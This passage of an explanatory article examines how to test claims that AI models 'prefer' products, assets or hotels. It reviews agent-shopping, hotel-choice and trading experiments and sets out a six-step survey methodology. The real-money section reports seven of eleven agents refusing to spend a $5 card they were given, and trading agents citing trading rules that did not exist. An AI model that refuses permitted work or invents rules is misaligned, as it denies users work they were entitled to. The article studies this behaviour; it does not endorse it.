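The figures give the chance that the agent buys a product it would otherwise buy 10% of the time. Position mattered as much as some of the labels. When a product moved from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row, Claude became about five times as likely to choose it. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect, and it remained when they received a plain list instead of a web page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one.

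Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, extended this approach to 28 models and hotel rooms in New York. The models made 3,600 choices between two or three hotels, and saw each set in two orders. For choices between two hotels, Kireyev estimated how price, reviews and other features changed the odds. Leaving out the other features, the model is:

ln(odds of A over B) = c + p × (ln price A − ln price B) + r × (review A − review B)

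Here c is the advantage of being listed first, p is the weight on price (normally negative) and r is the weight on the review score. A model that chooses more consistently has larger values of both p and r, just as a model does at a lower temperature. Dividing one by the other removes this effect and gives the amount the model would pay for one extra review point, at a price of $250 a night:

value of one point = (r / |p|) × $250

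For GPT-5.4, p is −7.02, so at $250 each extra dollar lowers the log odds by about 0.028. One review point raises them by about 3.0, which makes it worth $107. A point is worth $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Across the 20 models with reliable estimates, the value ranged from $68 to $1,071, while studies of human travellers imply no more than about $61. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms averaging $247 a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini booked rooms averaging $393.

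These dollar values depend heavily on the prompt. When Kireyev asked Phi-4 Mini to reason step by step, the value of a point fell from $1,020 to $147. For Gemma 2 9B, a prompt that described a client raised it from $70 to $215. Kireyev emphasises that no model's preference reversed, but this is a weak test, since it mostly means that models still preferred cheaper rooms and better reviews. As with the job titles, the ranking of the models, here by how much they favoured low prices over quality, was more stable across prompts than the dollar values.

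Five older or smaller models had no usable preferences, because they chose the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time. Nobody stayed in any of the rooms or paid for the products in the mock shop, so the choices resembled purchases but had no real consequences.

### Agents with real money

Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues, in *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, gave 11 agents a $5 prepaid card and told them to spend it however they liked. Seven refused and one stalled. The other three gave the money to charity, although one of them asked the researchers to complete the payment.

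The refusals mostly reflected rules about security and what an AI may do. An agent running GPT-5.1 advised the researchers to freeze the card because they had shared its details, and one running MiniMax 2.5 concluded that the researchers were committing fraud. Claude Code replied that it had no personal desires and no use for purchases. These agents acted very differently from the independent savers that models portrayed in the Bitcoin survey, where the prompt forbade this kind of reply.

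The donations also depended on context. ChatGPT's browser agent chose a digital rights group when it could use its memory of the account's owner, a security researcher. With memory switched off, it chose Médecins Sans Frontières. The researchers ran each setup once and wrote the paper for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, so the results show what can happen but not how often it does. Even if agents that spend money gave it to charity only half the time, three such agents would all donate in one trial out of eight.

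*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger deployment, in which 3,505 agents traded users' own ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, for 21 days. Users set limits and wrote strategies, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades among 12 novelty tokens. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model, and together they made about $20 million of trades.

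Before the launch, the builders tried 24 revisions of the prompt in a test environment, and some small changes had very large effects:

- Each trade cost 2.3% in fees. When the builders moved the sentence that said so from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of agents' reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%.
- In 57% of decisions to sell, agents cited trading rules that didn't exist. The builders removed wording that sounded like law and told the agents that past decisions were not precedents, and the figure fell to 3%.
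- Agents sold a token whose price was crashing, although its holders were due compensation. After the builders rewrote the prompt to explain the compensation before the crash, the share of available money that agents invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%.

The last change gave the agents a clearer account of the facts, so investing more may have been the right response. Even so, someone who measured the same model's "preference for investing" before and after the change would have got two very different results.

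Barton and colleagues didn't change their system's software during the live event, and most of the differences in how agents behaved came from users' settings. Agents on the lowest setting for trade size spent about 2% of their available ether on a trade, and those on the highest spent about 95%. The researchers conclude that reliability depends largely on the software around a model, which is the part they design. Their prompt comparisons support this, but the deployment used only one model, so it can't show how much using a different model would have changed the results.

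One preference did persist in trading decisions. In a separate test, the builders reconstructed market situations and rotated the tokens' names so that each set of figures appeared under different names. Across 18,560 runs, models chose tokens with animal names more often than others, even when their explanations cited only market data. This result resembles that of the job-title experiment, and a survey of stated reasons would not have found it.

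### Which meaning of "prefers" the evidence supports

The self-preference experiments provide the best evidence that a model has a lasting tendency, but that tendency depends on the identity it is given. Models reliably favour whatever identity the prompt assigns them, and a single line can change that identity. Some models may also have a lasting preference for predictions of a price reversal, though researchers have tested this with only one kind of evidence.

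The lists of investments, careers and fields of study are evidence that current models often recommend AI by default, because the questions resembled those users ask, were worded in several ways and didn't assign the model a role. The lists don't show whether the advice is good.

Associations in the training text are the most natural explanation for the effects of job titles and animal names, since changing only the title or name changes the answer. They probably also explain much of the Bitcoin survey's results. This is an inference, because none of these experiments traced an answer back to particular training text.

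Claims about how models act require evidence from agents. The shopping experiments support such claims for a particular model in a particular shop, and the trading deployment supports them for one model with its software and its users' settings. Neither real-money experiment tested the Bitcoin Policy Institute's forecast, because the $5 came on an ordinary payment card and the trading agents could hold only crypto.

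## How to test a claim that models prefer something

Psychologists and statisticians have several ways to check whether a finding depends on arbitrary choices. They developed most of them for human subjects and existing data, but the methods suit language models well because a surveyor can ask the same model any number of versions of a question. Together, the methods form a six-step procedure for testing a claim about preferences.

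### 1. State the claim

Before writing any questions, the surveyor should decide whether "prefers" refers to a model's advice, its actions or a lasting tendency, since each needs a different test. A claim about a lasting tendency needs the widest range of wordings and roles, because the tendency is supposed to persist through all of them.

The claim should also specify which models it covers and what result would refute it. "Models recommend Bitcoin to savers" is hard to test until someone adds, for example, that the claim is refuted if Bitcoin comes first in fewer than half of the question's wordings.

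### 2. List the changes that should not matter

The next step is to list changes that keep the question's meaning, such as reversing the options or replacing a word with a synonym. Khan and colleagues made two such changes to questions from international opinion surveys, reversing the answer scale and having models reply with a number instead of a phrase. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the original human surveys. Reversing the scale could therefore change which country a model appears to resemble most.

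Some rewordings change the question itself. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, treats a version that adds a criterion as a different instrument. By that rule, removing the eight properties of money from the Bitcoin Policy Institute's system prompt would create a second survey, and its results should be reported in a separate column. Kishore advises researchers to settle the substance of the question first, then vary only irrelevant features, and to have two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent before collecting answers.

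*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between defensible and equivalent options. A researcher could defend asking models either which asset is the best "store of value" or which is best to hold for ten years. But Claude Opus 4.7 ranked Bitcoin much higher on the second question than on the first, so the two questions probably measure different things, and an average of their results would not describe either one.

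Each version of a question also has to produce usable answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* tested five prompts on a multiple-choice exam, one of which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies to that prompt ran on until the software cut them off. Without the faulty prompt, differences between prompts accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. Including it and marking the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised that share to 70%. A critic could therefore make almost any survey look unreliable by adding one faulty version of a question.

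### 3. Cross the wordings, orders and roles

Crossing means running every combination of the listed choices. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company wants to know whether a model prefers its product X to a rival's. It writes three wordings of the question, lists X first or second, and gives the model the role of an adviser or a shopper, which makes 12 combinations, or cells. On average, the model chooses X 56% of the time. One wording adds 20 points to that average, another has no effect, and the third subtracts 20. Listing X first adds 10 points and listing it second subtracts 10. The adviser role adds 5 points and the shopper role subtracts 5.

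| | X first, adviser | X first, shopper | X second, adviser | X second, shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 91% | 81% | 71% | 61% |
| Wording B | 71% | 61% | 51% | 41% |
| Wording C | 51% | 41% | 31% | 21% |

To find out how much each choice contributes, the company squares its effects and averages them:

wording: (20² + 0² + 20²) / 3 = 267

order: (10² + 10²) / 2 = 100

role: (5² + 5²) / 2 = 25

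The total is 392, so wording accounts for 68% of the variance between cells, order for 26% and role for 6%.

The company could truthfully say that 91% of answers chose X, and its rival could say that 79% rejected it. Even "AI prefers X by 56% to 44%" would wrongly suggest a narrow but steady lead. A fair headline would be "Model picks X in 8 of 12 versions of a test, with support from 21% to 91%". The article should add that the wording mattered most and that two of the eight wins were by 51% to 49%.

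A smaller design would start from one cell and change one feature at a time. That would be enough here, because each invented effect is the same whatever the other choices are, but real effects often depend on those choices. For example, GPT-5 Mini's order effect changed direction with the question format, and a survey that varied the order in only one format would have missed this.

### 4. Decide how many wordings, models and runs to use

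Two products can appear in only two orders, so the company has tested both. Its three wordings, however, are a small sample of the ways to ask. Their averages are 76%, 56% and 36%, a standard deviation of 20 points. If the company treats them as a random sample of reasonable wordings, the margin of error on the overall average of 56% is about 50 points either way. Running the same 12 cells a thousand times each would not reduce that margin. With the same average and spread, the company would need roughly 45 wordings to establish that the average is above 50%.

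Generalizability theory extends this reasoning to several sources of error at once. Researchers in educational testing have long used it to separate a candidate's ability from the luck of getting a strict examiner or an easy question. Kishore applies it to models that grade language learners' writing. In a survey of preferences, the options take the place of the learners' texts, and the reliability coefficient becomes:

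G = V / (V + W/w + M/m + B/(w × m) + R/(w × m × r))

The small letters are the numbers of wordings (w), models (m) and runs of each combination (r). The capitals are variances:

| Term | Meaning in a survey of models |
|---|---|
| V | How much the options differ in their average score over all acceptable wordings and models |
| W | How far a change of wording helps some options and hurts others |
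| M | How far models disagree about the options |
| B | How far the effect of a wording differs from model to model |
| R | How much answers vary between identical runs, plus anything unexplained |

G is close to 1 when the differences between options are large compared with the errors, and close to 0 when they are small. A survey that also varies the role needs more terms of the same kind. Repeats help so little because r appears only in the denominator of the R term.

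Kishore illustrates this with simulated grades, so the figures are not evidence of how real models behave. Five runs of one prompt on one model agreed closely, with a median reliability of 0.93. But the reliability coefficient for a single grade fell to 0.74 when variation across prompts and models counted as error.

| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per text | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
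| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

If the claim covers only the three models tested, differences between them no longer count as error, and the last figure rises to 0.98. So the first step has to include naming the models the claim covers.

A high G doesn't make a survey valid. Kishore simulated grades with a deliberate bias, in which the models rewarded longer texts more than human graders did. Neither the reliability coefficient nor the usual measures of agreement with humans revealed it. A bias that all versions share can even raise G, because it makes the options look more different from one another. If every wording in a survey about money mentioned censorship resistance, the answers might agree closely for that reason.

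No fixed number of runs suits every survey. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed tests in which models recommended brands, and measured how reliably the number of brands in an answer differed between prompts. This reliability measure, G, was 0.96 across 250 different questions with five runs. Across five versions of one question about gifts, it was 0.27, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.52. Answers to versions of one question presumably differ much less than answers to separate questions, so the same random variation obscures more of the difference. The low figure could mean that wording hardly affected the number of brands, which would be good for a brand survey.

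Żatuchin recommends a small pilot to estimate the variances. If runs are the only source of error, the formula reduces to V / (V + R/r), which reaches 0.8 when r is 4R/V. The paper's first version set fixed numbers of runs, such as 15 for a G of 0.81, but Żatuchin has withdrawn them because they came from artificial data that the analysis code had generated. A company to which Żatuchin belongs sells the protocol as part of a product, so the protocol deserves the same scrutiny as other sponsored work.

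### 5. Fix the analysis before collecting the answers

Researchers can guard against selective reporting by registering a plan in advance, but a plan that covers only one version of the question is only a partial solution. If the company had registered wording A, with X listed first and the model as an adviser, it would have reported 91% in good faith.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, suggest committing to a set of versions instead. Each version, or specification, is one complete set of design choices. Researchers list all the reasonable specifications, show every result in order of size, and test whether the results as a whole are compatible with no effect. A specification is reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't merely duplicate another one.

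Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a 2014 finding by Kiju Jung and colleagues that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. Critics had proposed other analyses in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, and combined the options into 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most were in the direction Jung had reported, but only 37 of those were statistically significant. Readers could therefore see that the finding was fragile without deciding which critic was right.

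For the overall test, Simonsohn and colleagues randomly shuffled the hurricanes' names, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and reran all the specifications. Repeating this many times shows what the curve looks like when no such link exists.

A surveyor of models can run a similar test. If the model had no preference between X and its rival, their labels would be interchangeable within each wording. Swapping or not swapping the labels in each wording gives eight possible sets of results. In six of them, one product or the other leads by at least 12 points, which was X's actual lead. Winning 8 of the 12 cells is therefore very weak evidence that the model prefers X.

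Short and colleagues use the broader term multiverse analysis for systematically running all the defensible versions and reporting the spread of results. They recommend that researchers register how they chose the versions, including which combinations they rejected and why. In a survey of models, the plan should also specify how the judge model will sort answers, how the average will weight the models, and what will happen to refusals.

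### 6. Report every cell and repeat on new models

Averaging results across the different orders of the options can hide a model's tendency to choose by position. In the deadline test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 picked the payment that couldn't arrive by the deadline in 47% to 53% of its answers, which looks like guessing. Only the separate results for each order show that the model was mostly choosing by position.

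Wu published Bitcoin's rank under all eight framings, so other people can argue about what the ranks mean. For larger designs, a specification curve shows every result by plotting them from lowest to highest and marking under each one the choices that produced it. In the invented example, results from wording C would cluster at the low end and results from wording A at the high end.

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, presents GUIDE-LLM, the best-developed reporting standard for research with language models. The team developed it by polling experts. In the second round, 80 experts voted on each item, and only items with more than two-thirds of the votes stayed. The 14 items kept include the exact model version, the full prompts, any system-wide instructions, whether the model remembered earlier sessions, human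 checks of the output, and competing interests.

A sponsor could follow GUIDE-LLM and still publish only one favourable result. The company could report the 91%, attach the exact prompt and complete all 14 items. The experts considered asking for the reasons behind a prompt's design and for comparisons with other models, but neither item reached the threshold, and Feuerriegel and colleagues list both as optional.

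Two other proposals would help fill the gap. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) asks social scientists to summarise the other models, prompts and settings they tried before reaching their result. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) argues that any data analysis done by a model should come with a specification curve and the exact prompts. A sponsor who followed both proposals as well as GUIDE-LLM would have to report the other 11 cells.

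Even the number of attempts alone is useful, because the best of many noisy results is usually well above their average. *Hidden Measurement Error* calculates the expected excess by multiplying the standard deviation of the results by a factor that grows with the number of attempts. For 12 attempts and normally distributed results, the factor is about 1.6. The 12 cells have a standard deviation of about 20 points, so a reader who knew only those two numbers would expect the best cell to be about 32 points above the average, and it was actually 35 points above.

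Finally, the surveyor should run the unchanged survey on models released after the plan was fixed. Nobody could have adjusted the prompts to suit those models, so they provide a fairer test. The Institute's follow-up had this advantage. Companies update models without notice, so Kishore advises researchers to keep the raw answers and use open-weight models where they can.

### What this costs

Crossed designs grow quickly. Six features with three options each make 729 versions, before any repeats or additional models. A surveyor can run a random sample of these instead, which will show the spread of results. The gains from adding prompts, judges and repeats also level off. On a safety test, *Hidden Measurement Error* projected that three prompts and three judge models would cut the error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one prompt and one judge. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats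 would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost.

A survey that already repeats its questions may be able to vary its prompts without collecting more answers. Instead of repeating each scenario nine times, the Institute could have run it once with each combination of three system prompt wordings and three roles.

### Who should choose the prompts?

The more serious objection is that the sponsor chooses which wordings to test. It can test 50 and still get the result it wants if all 50 are biased toward that result. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* (2025) acknowledges that researchers can selectively add or omit versions, and proposes letting a crowd of contributors decide which to include.

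People who disagree about a claim could write the prompts together. A Bitcoin group and a banking association, for example, could each supply 20 wordings and explain any objections to the other's, and an outsider could run all 40. They should publish the results for each set separately as well as combined. If the models prefer Bitcoin in both sets, the banking association would have little reason to blame the wording. If they prefer it only in the Bitcoin group's set, the dispute is about which questions are fair, and more sampling won't settle it. Simonsohn and colleagues argue similarly that specification curves separate disagreement over which tests are valid from selective reporting of results.

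Negotiated prompts can be fair to both sides and still resemble nothing that anyone asks. Averaging over them can then mislead, because it gives every version equal weight. Suppose that 90% of real customers phrase their question like wording C and 5% each like A and B. X would then get 39% of the recommendations that customers see, not 56%:

0.05 × 76 + 0.05 × 56 + 0.90 × 36 = 39

Sampling prompts from real users solves this problem for claims about advice. The sample will include loaded questions from Bitcoin enthusiasts, but only in proportion to how often they ask them. But chat logs are private, companies control access to them, and one company's users may not resemble another's. Volunteers can write prompts instead, as they did for the headphone test. For claims about agents, the equivalent would be a sample of the instructions businesses give working agents, which may be even harder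 to get.

Jointly written prompts seem better for testing whether a preference persists under hostile wording, and prompts sampled from users seem better for showing what models tell people in practice. A sponsor who used neither kind can still publish the result if the headline describes the prompts used.

### Questions to ask about a published claim

- Does "prefers" refer to advice, to actions, or to answers given in an assigned role?
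- Has the sponsor published the whole prompt, including the system prompt?
- Could the models answer "neither" or "it depends", and how many did?
- How many differently worded versions did the sponsor try, and what was the lowest result?
- Would someone who dislikes the conclusion accept the wording as fair?
- Does the result hold without the models from any one company?
- Has anyone repeated the survey on newer models?
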